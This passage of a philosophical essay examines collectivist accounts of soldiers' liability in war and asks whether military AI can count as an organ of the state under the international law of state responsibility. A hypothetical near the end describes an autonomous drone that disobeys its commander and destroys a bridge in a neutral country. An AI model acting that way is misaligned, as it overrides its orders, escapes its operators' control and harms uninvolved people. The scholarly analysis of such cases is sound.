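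It wouldn't be enough for Kutz to appeal instead to the fact that the pilot, unlike the gunmen, was sent by a foreign state. If A sent an agent to poison one of B's ministers in peacetime, she would be acting for A just as much as the pilot is, but most people would think that B could put her on trial. Rousseau would have agreed, since he called a foreigner who kills a prince's subjects without declaring war on him a brigand, not an enemy. So Kutz needs a reason why open war makes a difference, beyond the fact that the killer acts for a group. His argument about political luck might supply one, because people disagree about the justice of wars more often than about poisoning, but as we have seen, that argument doesn't depend on collective action.

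The charge of alchemy is more serious for Walzer, who thinks the pilot does nothing wrong. He can say that the soldiers on the bridge lost their immunity by becoming soldiers, not through anything A's citizens arranged among themselves. But this repeats the argument about dangerous men. He could instead rely on the fact that the pilot acts for a community. Jonathan Parry's *Community, Liability, and Just Conduct in War* objects that if acting for the right kind of group lets people kill those who have not made themselves liable, we lose the best explanation of why they may not kill civilians. B's soldiers and civilians are equally innocent of the invasion, so it is hard to see why the pilot's relationship to A would let her kill only the soldiers.

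This objection is weaker against Kutz, because the immunity he defends doesn't make it permissible to kill anyone. He only has to explain why it doesn't cover killing civilians, and his explanation is that a court can decide whether a soldier aimed at civilians without deciding whether the war was just.

A collectivist could also make a weaker claim, about rules. Janina Dill accepts McMahan's moral analysis but thinks the laws of war should still treat soldiers and civilians as classes, because in the confusion of war soldiers usually can't tell who is liable, and both sides often believe they are in the right. Kutz is sympathetic to Dill's view, which he distinguishes from the "full-bore collectivist analysis" that he and others have suggested. He agrees that war within such rules is less evil than war without them, but calls this "a distinction to tolerate, not to celebrate". The weaker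 claim looks defensible, but a collectivist who falls back on it gives up the claim that the pilot and the soldiers on the bridge are moral equals, and keeps only the claim that the law should treat them as if they were.

### What Americans think

Both sides in this debate make claims about what people believe. Walzer writes that "we draw a line" between the war and its conduct. Barry and Christie quote McMahan as saying that leaders have always started wars amid a "general and largely unquestioned belief" in moral equality. In *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, Sagan and Valentino (2019) tested whether Americans hold this belief.

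Sagan and Valentino showed people news stories about two invented countries, Eastland and Westria. In some versions, Westria had seized Eastland's territory and oil fields, and Eastland counterattacked. In others, Eastland attacked Westria without provocation. They also varied whether Eastland's soldiers were volunteers or unenthusiastic conscripts, and in some versions the soldiers massacred women and children. The polling company YouGov weighted the sample of 750 Americans to match the population, according to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit war crimes*. The margin of error was 4 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for people who read any one version.

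The participants seem to have understood the stories. On average, 84% answered a comprehension question correctly on the first attempt, and the others did so after rereading. More than five times as many people thought Eastland was justified when it counterattacked as when it attacked without provocation.

Participants judged soldiers in the unjust war to be less ethical than soldiers in the just war, even when both fought in exactly the same way. Many supported harsh punishments for soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war. McMahan notes in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* that people also tended not to treat duress as an excuse, although he and Walzer both think it matters.

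When the soldiers who committed the massacre were fighting an unjust war, 18.5% of participants wanted no punishment of any kind, compared with 43% when the soldiers were fighting a just war. Sagan and Valentino say that half of their participants were willing to let the crime go unpunished in the just war. Sagan told Stanford News that he had previously thought Americans were this forgiving only of their own military. Eastland is an invented country, so loyalty to American troops can't easily explain the result.

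In *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), a comment on the study, the political scientist Robert Keohane says that somebody should replicate the survey before anyone draws broad conclusions from it. Walzer's response, *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), calls the findings disturbing but suggests that different questions might produce different answers. He would ask people about reciprocity, such as how each side should treat its prisoners of war, and he expects their answers to support the moral equality of soldiers. This is plausible, but people might favour equal treatment just to protect their own country's prisoners. They would then be supporting an equal rule, which McMahan also accepts, and not the view that both sides act permissibly.

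Even a perfect replication couldn't show that the doctrine of moral equality is false. If popular opinion counted against the doctrine, it would also count against punishing soldiers who massacre civilians for a just cause, and neither Walzer nor McMahan would accept that. The question about whether soldiers were "ethical" is also hard to interpret. A participant who judged them unethical might have meant that they acted wrongly, that they deserved blame, or only that she disliked what they were fighting for.

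The data make it harder for Walzer to claim that most people already draw the line he describes, but they are also awkward for McMahan. Barry and Christie report his hope that there would be fewer unjust wars if people stopped believing in moral equality. If many Americans already reject it, at least when they read about other countries' wars, this hope looks less realistic. McMahan himself holds that most people who fight in unjust wars think their war is just, which suggests that believing only just combatants may fight won't stop them. Sagan and Valentino also argue that writing McMahan's principles into the laws of war would strengthen people's tendency to excuse the killing of civilians by the side they favour.

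### What Walzer and Kutz would tell the pilot

Walzer would say the pilot does nothing wrong when she bombs the bridge. She attacks a military target, she harms no civilians, and she did not make the decision to invade B. Only A's leaders are accountable for the invasion, and B's forces must treat her as a prisoner of war if they capture her. If she bombed a village instead, she would be accountable for that.

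Kutz would say that A's pilot wrongs every soldier she kills on the bridge, and that their deaths should trouble her conscience. B may kill her in battle, but after the war it would normally have to release her without trying her for the attack. He is less certain that this protection extends to a war like A's, since he thinks that an invasion to take another nation's resources looks "clearly beyond the pale on its face" unless something like a genuine dispute over a colonial border lies behind it. The abstract of *The Difference Uniforms Make* leaves "very limited" room for holding soldiers liable when they fight an unjust war by lawful means. A pilot who kills people only because her state wants their land may be one of the few who can be held liable.

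## Collectivists who hold soldiers liable for their state's wrong

Walzer and Kutz use the collective nature of war in different ways to protect the pilot. Bazargan (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, thinks they "get things backwards". He agrees that people wage war together, but takes this as a reason to deny that soldiers on the two sides are moral equals. If the invasion of B is a wrong that many people commit together, the pilot's share in it seems to count against her.

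Noam Zohar reached a similar conclusion twenty years earlier, when he was trying to explain how B's gunners may kill blameless soldiers. Bazargan instead wants to explain how they may kill soldiers who threaten nobody.

### Zohar: innocent soldiers of an aggressor nation

Suppose the pilot sincerely and blamelessly believes that B was about to attack. McMahan would say she is liable anyway, because she chose to fly. Zohar can't say this, because he thinks it is wrong to kill a morally innocent person even in self-defence. He also thinks most enemy soldiers may be innocent, so anyone who isn't a pacifist has to explain why B's gunners may shoot at them.

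Barry and Christie and McMahan both describe the answer Zohar gave in 1993, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may kill a morally innocent person in individual self-defence.
2. Many of A's soldiers are morally innocent as individuals.
3. In a war, however, people also face each other as nations, and A's soldiers face B as agents of an aggressor.
4. B can't resist the aggressor without killing particular people.
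5. So B's soldiers may kill A's soldiers, including the innocent ones.

Zohar keeps both the individual and the collective perspective. The pilot is innocent as an individual but a legitimate target as A's agent. The soldiers on the bridge keep their immunity because they are innocent as individuals and are agents of a nation that has done nothing wrong.

The fourth step gives the conclusion little support. A hostage doesn't lose her right to life just because the police can reach the gunman only by killing her. So the reason the pilot has lost hers has to come from the third step, and many people will doubt that someone who is not guilty herself could lose that right by serving a guilty nation. Barry and Christie hold that blameless soldiers are not liable even when they fight for an unjust cause.

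Zohar (2014), in *Purity of Arms and the Immunity of Non-Combatants*, insists that civilians keep their immunity even if their soldiers lose theirs because their nation is an aggressor. He thinks the immunity of civilians needs no argument, whereas the permission to kill soldiers does, since most soldiers never shoot at anyone. If a war were just many separate duels, self-defence would justify killing only the few who shoot. But an army acts as an organisation, and Zohar says that everyone who wears its uniform helps it to function and so is part of the threat. When fighters have no uniforms, he looks at what they do, and counts people who prepare bombs or order missile attacks as "involved".

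This explains why the newspaper owner who campaigned for the invasion is not a target, but the explanation doesn't depend on whose cause is just. B's soldiers wear uniforms too, and their army threatens A's. Zohar remarks that if Israel and Syria went to war, the soldiers on each side would not see those on the other as murderers. Taken alone, the argument from uniforms seems to make both armies legitimate targets, which fits Lazar's classification of Zohar as a defender of equality better than Barry and Christie's classification of him as a critic. To make only A's soldiers legitimate targets, we must add the earlier premise that A is the aggressor.

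### Bazargan: the sleeping look-out

Bazargan wants to escape Lazar's dilemma, which arises because many soldiers contribute no more to a war than ordinary civilians do. As evidence of this, he cites interviews by the American general S. L. A. Marshall, who concluded that only 15–25% of Allied riflemen in the Second World War fired when facing an exposed enemy. Critics have questioned Marshall's methods, though Bazargan points to a later writer who defends the findings. Bazargan's argument depends little on the figure, because he thinks contribution would be the wrong basis for liability even if ineffective soldiers were rare.

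He imagines a criminal who hires five people to rob a bank and tells them the plan includes killing the witnesses. One of them, J, keeps watch from a balcony above the bank. She falls asleep, and the robbery would have gone ahead without her. A few blocks away, a radio enthusiast overhears the robbers just before they go in. She phones the bank but gets a recorded message. J is the only robber she can see, and if she shoots J, the body will land in the street near the getaway driver and the gang will give up.

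Bazargan thinks she may shoot, although she would not be allowed to do this to a bystander. J isn't contributing to the murders, so the enthusiast would be killing her only because her death is useful. He explains J's liability in three steps:

1. J has a participatory intention, because she intends to act according to a role whose function is to contribute to what the gang does.
2. By willingly taking on this role, she becomes a part author of what the gang does, even if she turns out to be no help.
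3. Being a part author of a wrong can make her liable to harm that is necessary to prevent it.

Similarly, when a squad rescues a prisoner of war, soldiers who only gave covering fire can say "we carried him to safety". If the squad massacred civilians on the way, they have to say "we" about the massacre too.

Kutz also uses participatory intentions, but he defines them as intentions to contribute to the group's act. Bazargan requires only an intention to act according to one's role, so a soldier who doesn't care about the war and just wants to be paid still counts as a participant.

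The clerk asleep in his barracks was a difficult case for Walzer, but Bazargan can treat him like J. If the clerk volunteered, B's forces may kill him when this is necessary to stop the invasion. Taxpayers may share authorship of the invasion too, but Bazargan thinks their share is too small to make killing them permissible. The share depends on how much a person's role is meant to contribute, not on how much the person achieves, and a taxpayer's role is meant to contribute very little. As evidence that support troops have more substantial roles, he points out that training a combat engineer costs far more than an average citizen pays in tax. This is a crude measure, since training an army musician probably also costs far more than that.

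Bazargan makes an exception for conscripts who face long imprisonment or worse if they refuse. They aren't to blame for taking on the role, so they aren't liable as accomplices, though they can still become liable by posing a threat themselves. He makes no similar exception for soldiers who are blamelessly mistaken about the cause, because anyone who joins a war knows that it involves killing and that the cause might turn out to be unjust, and so gambles with innocent people's lives. If one of B's gunners had no better evidence about his war than the pilot had about hers, Bazargan accepts that the difference between them is a matter of luck.

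Many wars have both just and unjust aims. Suppose A also wanted to stop a massacre near the border. The pilot would still be liable for the unjust part of the war, but killing her might be disproportionate if it allowed the massacre to continue. Bazargan advises B to stop resisting A's just aim, after which it could fight A's soldiers without this risk of disproportionate killing. He concedes that soldiers may be moral equals in some wars where both sides insist on pursuing a mixture of just and unjust aims.

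### Does J's case support the theory?

McMahan told Bazargan that an individualist could explain J's liability by her culpability, since she knowingly joined a plan to murder people. Bazargan replies that it would then be permissible to kill any culpable but unsuccessful murderer to prevent an unrelated murder elsewhere in the world, which seems strange.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that culpability isn't enough for liability without some connection to the threat, not that the connection is enough by itself. Perhaps J is liable because she is both culpable and connected to the threat, in which case we can conclude little from the example about a clerk who sincerely believes that his country is defending itself.

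The appeal to risk doesn't fully close this gap. McMahan's careful driver also takes a risk and is unlucky, but his car is about to kill the pedestrian, whereas just as many people would have died if the clerk had stayed at home. The clerk gambled on being a part author of something just, and one can accept that he lost without accepting that B's soldiers may kill him for it. Bazargan also appeals to criminal law, which can convict accomplices who made no difference. But courts punish people for what they have done, and that doesn't require a theory of whom we may kill to stop somebody else.

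His theory is more convincing for soldiers who know that their war is unjust. If the clerk keeps volunteering even though he knows that A only wants B's land, he looks much more like J.

### Can a state be liable to attack?

Zohar and Bazargan both ask when a person is liable, whereas Tanguay-Renaud (2017), in *Can States be Corporately Liable to Attack in War?*, asks the question about the state. He explains that individualists influenced by McMahan would find this question odd because they treat talk of a state's rights or liability as shorthand for more complicated facts about individuals. They also complain that theories about states overlook morally important differences between the people who take part in a war.

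A can be liable only if it can have rights and be responsible for losing them, which depends on whether some groups are agents. Even if A can, and has lost its right against attack by invading B, it is still unclear what this means for the people who serve A.

If a company keeps pumping poison into a river, and people downstream can save themselves only by wrecking the pumps, the company has no complaint about the loss of its property. But they may not shoot the night watchman just because the company is liable. They would need a reason that applied to him. In *From Moral Agency to Collective*, Marion Smiley makes the related argument that a group's moral responsibility belongs to the group itself and can't, as such, be distributed among its members.

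So even if A is liable, it does not follow that B may kill A's soldiers without a further premise. Zohar's premise is that soldiers face the enemy as agents of their nation, and Bazargan's is that they willingly took on a role in the wrong. Without some such premise, B would be free to seize A's ships or disable its computers, but the people on the ships or near the computers would keep whatever rights they had.

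The drone case is easier because nobody is on board, so B's gunners don't have to ask whether A's liability extends to anyone else. The drone has no rights of its own. A presumably owns it and might object to losing it, but if A is liable, the gunners don't wrong A by shooting it down.

### Ordinary rules, with room for groups

Kim (2022), in *Reductive Collectivism and a Moral Justification for Killing in War*, develops an account of action in war that gives groups a role without holding that war has moral rules of its own. Like Bazargan, he uses shared participatory intentions to explain how individuals become complicit in what a group does. He adds that members of an organisation can have two kinds of participatory intention, and that how complicit they are depends on which kind they have. He argues that most soldiers on the unjust side are liable to be killed and most of its civilians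 are not.

In this kind of theory, the group's act matters, but the intentions belong to individuals. Bazargan says we can explain a cooperative project by the attitudes of the people in it, so he doesn't need A to have a mind or will of its own. The rules are also familiar, because the law already treats a getaway driver as an accomplice.

*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* defends a middle position about value, on which the moral principles that apply elsewhere also apply in war, but some states have a special status that doesn't reduce entirely to that of their citizens. The argument starts from the problem of an invader who will hurt only those who resist. The philosopher David Rodin thinks people may not kill merely to protect political rights, and he compares losing those rights to the hostile takeover of a company with a distinctive culture, such as Cadbury. Fabre would let the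 invaded state's soldiers fight for their lives once the invaders threaten them, much as the owner of a vase may when threatened, but they would then be defending only themselves and not their country.

The proposed solution is to count goods that people can have only together, such as self-determination, and to let a state give some preference to its own way of life. Defensive killing must still be proportionate, but B has more at stake to weigh. States below a threshold of value have less right to this preference. Lazar doubts that such a view would keep the ordinary rules, because the goods worth killing for in ordinary life are not enough to justify killing in war.

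Whichever label is right, this view makes the pilot's position worse. If B's independence has value beyond the well-being of its citizens, she is helping to destroy more than an individualist would recognise. But the view concerns how serious the wrong is and doesn't establish who is liable for it, so it can't replace Bazargan's account of complicity.

### Losing a right by belonging

Barry and Christie describe collectivism as the view that belonging to a group can change a person's rights and liabilities "irrespective of his behaviour". Critics find this the hardest part to accept. We would not let someone kill a man because his brother is a murderer, and it seems no better to kill him because his country is an aggressor. McMahan also objects that soldiers are no more part of the collective than civilians are, so if membership were enough for liability, the aggressor's civilians would be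 liable too.

Zohar can answer that the relevant membership is in the army, not the nation. Soldiers keep a fighting organisation going, unlike civilians of the same nationality. But the objection still applies to conscripts who had no real choice about joining, and Zohar's argument was supposed to cover them.

Bazargan has a better answer, because enlisting is something a person does. The clerk is liable for taking on a role and continuing to act in it, not for being a citizen of A. Bazargan says that civilians who are military scientists or senior officials can also be liable, because their roles are meant to contribute more than a typical soldier's. His view also lets him exempt the conscript, but B can then no longer treat everyone in an enemy uniform as liable, which was one of the attractions of collectivism.

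Bazargan also largely avoids the objection about civilians that Parry raises in *Community, Liability, and Just Conduct in War*, because Bazargan doesn't claim that belonging to B gives its soldiers any extra permission to kill. On his view, they may kill A's soldiers because of what A's soldiers have done. Zohar is more exposed to the objection, because he thinks B's soldiers may do things to defend their nation that they could not do to defend themselves.

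### The drone's share in the wrong

On Zohar's view, if the commander sends the drone instead of the pilot, the soldiers on the bridge are still agents of a nation defending itself and keep their immunity. An attack that kills them wrongs them, whether a person or a machine carries it out. McMahan observes that when a collective's action is wrong, the wrongness seems to pass to the individual acts that make it up. If the strike is A's act, then, it is part of A's invasion and shares in the wrong, so attributing it to A doesn't make it permissible.

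Bazargan's theory doesn't make the drone an accomplice, however. The drone has a role whose function is to contribute to the invasion, but he bases complicity on a participant willingly taking on that function. A's engineers gave the drone its function, and it had no chance to decline. Even an AI that could form intentions might resemble a conscript more than a volunteer if its makers trained it for the role and it could not leave.

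The people behind the drone don't have this excuse. Suppose an engineer writes new targeting software for the invasion, but the update fails to install and the drone flies with the old version. Her work made no difference to the attack, so McMahan's theory would have trouble holding her liable without relying on her culpability. On Bazargan's theory, she is a part author of the attack because she willingly took on a role that was meant to help. B may kill her only if killing her is necessary to stop the invasion, which is unlikely, but she can't excuse herself by saying that the war was A's act.

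The same is true of the pilot and the commander. A wages the war on B, but the people who serve A take part in it, and if Bazargan is right, they are liable if the war turns out to be unjust. This gives them a strong reason to ask whether the cause is just before they join. To show that they may leave that question to A's leaders, one needs a further argument, for instance that soldiers owe obedience to a legitimate state. The claim that the drone may ignore the cause also needs a further argument, and it can't simply be that the drone acts for A, because the pilot does too.

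## The case for treating military AI as an organ of the state

State A recruited the pilot, trained her and sent her to the bridge, which is why a collectivist can say that A acted through her. A also acquired the drone, gave it a task and sent it to the same bridge. The argument for treating the drone as an organ of A starts from this similarity:

1. A state can be an agent, and waging war is one of the things it does.
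2. A state acts through parts to which it has assigned functions. When a part carries out its function, the state acts.
3. Armed forces can assign such a function to military AI, for instance by leaving it to choose which bridge to attack.
4. So what military AI does in carrying out that function is the state's act.

Three philosophers and the International Law Commission each support part of this argument, but none of them holds the whole view. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the first premise. The Commission's rules on state responsibility are a legal version of the second, though it wrote them with human officials in mind. Michael Robillard comes closest to the third, but he would look beyond the state for the people responsible.

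### How a state can be an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that social scientists can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. He is answering sceptics who think that "A wants B's land" is just shorthand for what A's leaders want. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. List thinks this gives us a provisional reason to believe that such groups really are agents, much as we have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields because they are useful in physics. The argument doesn't extend to every group. We don't explain what the pedestrians on a street do by ascribing aims to them as a group, and workers on strike can act together without forming a new agent.

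Building on his work with Pettit, List counts something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in the light of those beliefs.

A seems to meet all three. Its intelligence service keeps an official picture of B's defences, its government has adopted the aim of taking B's land, and its army can pursue that aim. A cat also meets them. List calls this intentional agency and distinguishes it from moral agency, which requires the capacity to judge right and wrong and to respond to those judgments. He thinks well-run organisations can have moral agency too, because they have procedures for asking whether a course of action is permissible, but the first premise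 requires only intentional agency.

The argument from social science is less convincing if people talk about group agents only for convenience. B's generals may say that A wants the land because this is quicker than describing what each of A's ministers wants. But sceptics about group agents have a harder time explaining cases in which a group reaches a judgment that none of its members holds.

Suppose A's cabinet will order an attack on the bridge only if B's army is approaching, the army needs this bridge, and bombing would destroy it. Three ministers have the following opinions:

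| | Army approaching? | Bridge needed? | Bombing would work? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the cabinet votes directly on the attack, ministers unanimously reject it, even though the cabinet's own answers to the three questions support attacking. Voting on the three questions and drawing the conclusion from them keeps the cabinet consistent, but it then orders an attack that every minister thinks is a mistake. List cites formal results, some from his work with Pettit, showing that this problem is general. A group may be able to keep its judgments consistent only if its view on a question can differ from its members' views.

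An individualist can reply that individuals did everything that happened, since the ministers cast the votes and somebody chose the procedure. List accepts that the members' attitudes and the group's structure together determine the group's attitudes, but he denies that this lets us replace the group's judgment with the members' judgments. The cabinet example supports him, because A judged that the attack was worth making although nobody in the room did.

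### Who belongs to the state

Even if some groups are agents, we still have to specify which group A is. Collins and Lawford-Smith's *Responsibility for States' Actions* describes several candidates, including the citizens taken together, the government, and the leader alone, and two ways of testing them. One is to check whether the state satisfies a theory of group agency. The other is to list the features that matter, such as control by the group and voluntary membership, and check for those.

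Collins and Lawford-Smith illustrate the first method with a theory by Pettit and David Schweikard, on which the members of a group agent must jointly set its goals, form the judgments that guide it, and decide who will act for it. To act jointly, each member must intend that they do the thing together and intend to do her part, and she must intend this because she believes that the others intend to do theirs. Citizens might meet these conditions when they vote in an election. It is less clear that they jointly set the state's goals, because they may be handing that job to politicians. Collins and Lawford-Smith think one could argue either way, since politicians remain answerable to voters and delegation might itself be a way of setting goals.

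Whether the drone is part of A also depends on what A is. If A is just its leader, then A is certainly an agent, but the drone is something that one person uses. If A is its citizens taken together, the pilot is part of A but the drone is not. Collins and Lawford-Smith also mention the philosopher Brian Epstein in connection with the idea that a state consists of people plus material infrastructure. On that view, the drone could literally be part of A, but so could the missile, the runway and the finance ministry's office equipment.

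The organ argument works best if A is something like its executive, legislature, courts and public service, a narrower conception developed by Lawford-Smith. Such a group has procedures for making decisions and giving people jobs. The drone still wouldn't be a member under Pettit and Schweikard's conditions unless it could intend to do its part because it believed that others would do theirs. It would also fail a test that required members to volunteer, but so would A's conscripts. However, the theory requires the members to decide who will act for the group, and they could presumably choose an outsider, as a club does when it hires a lawyer. So a defender of the argument can say that the drone is part of the means by which A acts without saying that it belongs to A in the way a minister does.

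### Whether the parts have to be people

List suggests that a group agent is itself a kind of artificial intelligence. He argues that agency can run on biological hardware in a person, electronic hardware in a robot, and social hardware in a company or a state, and he adds that technology may blur these boundaries. If a system is an agent because of how it is organised rather than what it is made of, it is hard to see why every decision-making part of a state should have to be human.

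Robillard's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, which summarises his 2017 article "No Such Thing as Killer Robots", similarly argues that we should judge an autonomous weapon as we would any other social institution. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of collective decision procedures runs in software or in an office building full of workers.

Suppose A has twelve officers who decide which bridges to bomb by applying a manual to maps and reports. Nobody doubts that their decisions are A's. A then replaces them one at a time with software that applies the same manual to the same information, until no officers are left. It would be strange if A had stopped choosing its targets partway through. B's generals would notice no difference, and they could still predict the next attack by asking what A wants and what A believes about the river. The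 philosopher Daniel Dennett treats successful prediction of this kind as the test of whether something is an agent, while List treats it as evidence.

The fact that the bombing is A's act isn't enough to make the software an organ of A. Suppose A instead replaced the officers with a coin toss and bombed whichever bridge came up. The bombing would still be A's act, because A decided to use the coin, but nobody would call the coin an organ of A, since how it lands has no connection to A's aims. The software selects this bridge because B's army is likely to use it, and would have selected another if the reports had been different. For a time, the drone's software may hold A's only up-to-date judgment about where B's army will cross.

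That also explains why the third premise refers to choosing a bridge. If any function were enough, missiles and boots would be organs of the state too. The function has to be forming or applying the state's judgments, a job A could otherwise have given to an officer. Many military systems will fall between an ordinary missile and an officer. An AI that only keeps a missile pointed at a target chosen by an officer seems close to the ordinary missile, whereas one that ranks targets for an officer to approve does some of a staff officer's work. Whether the drone is still a weapon when it performs such a function is a further question.

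### List's doubt and Robillard's

List himself gives a reason to resist the conclusion. He thinks AI systems above a certain threshold of autonomy are new agents, distinct from the people who design, own and operate them. People make up a group agent, but they typically only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. List compares the designer to a parent, who helps make a child the person she is but isn't normally responsible for what she does as an adult. If the drone is related to A as an adult child is to her parents, its attack on the bridge is not A's act.

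The pilot has parents too, however, and they aren't responsible for the bombing. A is responsible, even though the pilot is a separate agent, because she was doing a job for A when she dropped the bomb. An adult child usually lives by her own aims, whereas the drone went to the bridge to carry out A's. So the drone could be an organ of A whether or not it is a separate agent. List's argument would count against the organ view only if the drone had in some sense left A's service.

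But the distinction between members and causes weakens the analogy with a group. List says that a group agent can't act unless some of its members act, and every human member of A may be asleep when the drone selects the bridge. One could say that A acted earlier, when the commander launched the drone, and that the attack was only a consequence, or that List's principle holds for groups made up entirely of people and must be amended once a group gives some of its decisions to machines. The organ view depends on the second answer, which List's remarks about hardware make attractive, but he doesn't give it.

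Robillard raises a different doubt: he thinks an autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we might wrong it by switching it off or sending it to fight for us. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, depending on what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. He worries that people who look for something between the two will stop examining their own conduct.

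A collectivist can agree that the drone isn't a half-agent and still add the state to Robillard's list of candidates. Robillard already tells us to examine how the system of programmers and users that produced the harm is organised, and List might call such an organised system a group agent. Robillard is still right to worry that "A did it" is a convenient thing for a negligent engineer to say, but List's account doesn't excuse her. List thinks people share responsibility for what a group or an AI system does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the system. These roles fit the commander, the minister and the engineer respectively.

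Toni Erskine's talk in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) distinguishes "flesh-and-blood, institutional, and synthetic moral agency", and its title links the distinction to avoiding misplaced responsibility. The pilot is an agent of the first kind, A might be one of the second, and a drone that could make moral judgments would be one of the third. The organ argument traces the drone's attack to an institutional agent, so it doesn't require any synthetic moral agents and would work equally well if the drone understood nothing about what it was doing.

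At the same conference, David Storrs-Fox asked whether a group agent that combines humans and AI could be blameworthy, and Kendy Hess discussed organisational structure as a form of AI technology. A state that fights with drones might be such a mixed group. But if the state can be blamed for an attack, its blame need not depend on the drone being blameworthy.

### The legal model

International lawyers have to decide which acts are a state's own, because a state can break its obligations only through people and institutions. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. So even if the drone's attack is A's act, A has not necessarily done anything unlawful.

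The articles most relevant to the drone are 4, 5 and 8, which describe whose conduct counts as the state's, and 7, which covers conduct that goes beyond instructions.

| | Whose conduct | When it is the state's act | If it exceeds instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | An organ of the state | When the organ acts as an organ | Still the state's act, under article 7 |
| Article 5 | A person or entity that isn't an organ but has governmental powers by law | When it acts in that capacity | Still the state's act, under article 7 |
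| Article 8 | Any other person or group | When the state in fact instructs, directs or controls the conduct | Article 7 does not apply |

The pilot falls under article 4. An organ can have any function and any rank, so it makes no difference that she is a junior officer who had no say in the invasion. The drone's status is less clear. Under article 4, organs include "any person or entity" with that status under the state's own law. A could perhaps give the drone this status by statute, although the drafters were presumably thinking of ministries and councils when they wrote "entity". The word "include" suggests that A's own law is not the only way to identify an organ, so A couldn't necessarily escape responsibility by listing the drone as equipment.

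Article 5 also uses the word "entity", and a defender of the organ view could fall back on it. If A's law empowers an AI to approve attacks, the AI might exercise governmental authority even if it isn't strictly an organ. Article 8 fits less well because it mentions only persons and groups of persons.

The cases on article 8 show what A would gain if lawyers treated the drone like an outsider. Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice that everything the contras did was attributable to the United States, which supported the rebels. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but attributed the contras' acts to it only in particular instances where it had taken part and given directions. The contras' general dependence on American support wasn't enough. In the later *Tadić* case, an international criminal tribunal accepted "overall control", which meant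 paying for and equipping the forces and also helping to plan and supervise military operations. The Commission points out that the tribunal was considering individual criminal responsibility and which rules of war applied, not the responsibility of a state.

On the stricter of these tests, A might deny responsibility for anything the drone did without specific direction. A could then reduce its responsibility by giving its drones more freedom. This perverse result gives lawyers a reason to treat the drones as an organ of the state rather than like a rebel group with a foreign sponsor.

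But they may need neither for the attack on the bridge. The commander is an organ of A, so his decision to launch the drone is A's act, just as a decision to fire a missile would be. A lawyer who wants to hold A responsible often doesn't need to show more than that.

### When the drone exceeds its orders

The two approaches lead to different conclusions when the drone does something the commander didn't order. Suppose he tells it to stay inside B and stop B's army from crossing the river. The drone calculates that the army could go around through neutral state C, so it crosses into C and destroys a bridge there.

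If the pilot had done this on her own initiative, article 7 would make it A's act, provided that she acted in her official capacity. Similarly, the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The Commission reads this as clearly covering acts against orders. Her motives don't matter either. The rule doesn't cover purely private conduct, such as robbing a shop while on leave.

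Article 7 doesn't require an organ to understand the order it exceeds. If the drone is an organ, or an entity with governmental powers, the article seems to cover what it did in C. The drone may even be an easier case than the pilot because it can't act privately, as a pilot would if he robbed a shop while on leave. It could do little in service except in the capacity A gave it. An exception might be a drone that B's hackers had seized, since it would no longer be acting for A.

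If the drone isn't an organ, C has a harder case. A then only built and launched the drone, and C may have to show that doing so breached an obligation. A could answer that its engineers tested the drone thoroughly and its commander gave it a clear instruction. States will be able to give this answer more often as systems become harder to predict. List quotes the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argues that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle foresee everything the machines will do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them, and C's lawyers might too, but they would still be arguing about A's precautions. If the drone were an organ, article 7 would let them start from the fact that A had bombed a bridge in C.

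A might also plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. Under article 23, a state can't use this excuse if it assumed the risk of the situation. A state that sends out an armed drone knowing it can't fully predict what the drone will do seems to have assumed that risk.

So article 7 could cover an AI that exceeds its orders, but only if lawyers accept that an AI can be an organ or an empowered entity. The purpose of the rule favours accepting this, because a state shouldn't be able to give something weapons and a mission and then disown it when it disobeys.

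### Does attribution show who acted?

That purpose also suggests an objection. A court can make a firm pay for a delivery driver's carelessness without finding that the firm itself did the driving. Article 4 says that an organ's conduct "shall be considered" an act of the state, and this might likewise be a rule for assigning consequences rather than a finding about who acted. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that an AI could make its owner liable much as an employee makes an employer liable, even if the AI was not a moral agent. If attribution works this way, the legal model does not support the claim that A bombed the bridge through the drone.

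Two of the Commission's other rules strengthen the objection. Under article 10, if rebels form the new government, their conduct during the rebellion becomes the conduct of the state. Whether the state shelled a village in March could then depend on whether the rebels took the capital in June. Under article 11, a state can also make conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it afterwards, though outside the law a person cannot make it true that she did something by claiming it later.

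A defender of the organ view should concede that these rules are not about agency. But article 4 applies because of the position the organ held when it acted, not because of a later event such as the end of a war or a government announcement. The Nicaragua case is also hard to explain if courts care only about finding someone to bear the cost. The United States could have paid for everything the contras did, yet the court asked which of their acts the United States had directed or taken part in, which is close to asking whose acts they were.

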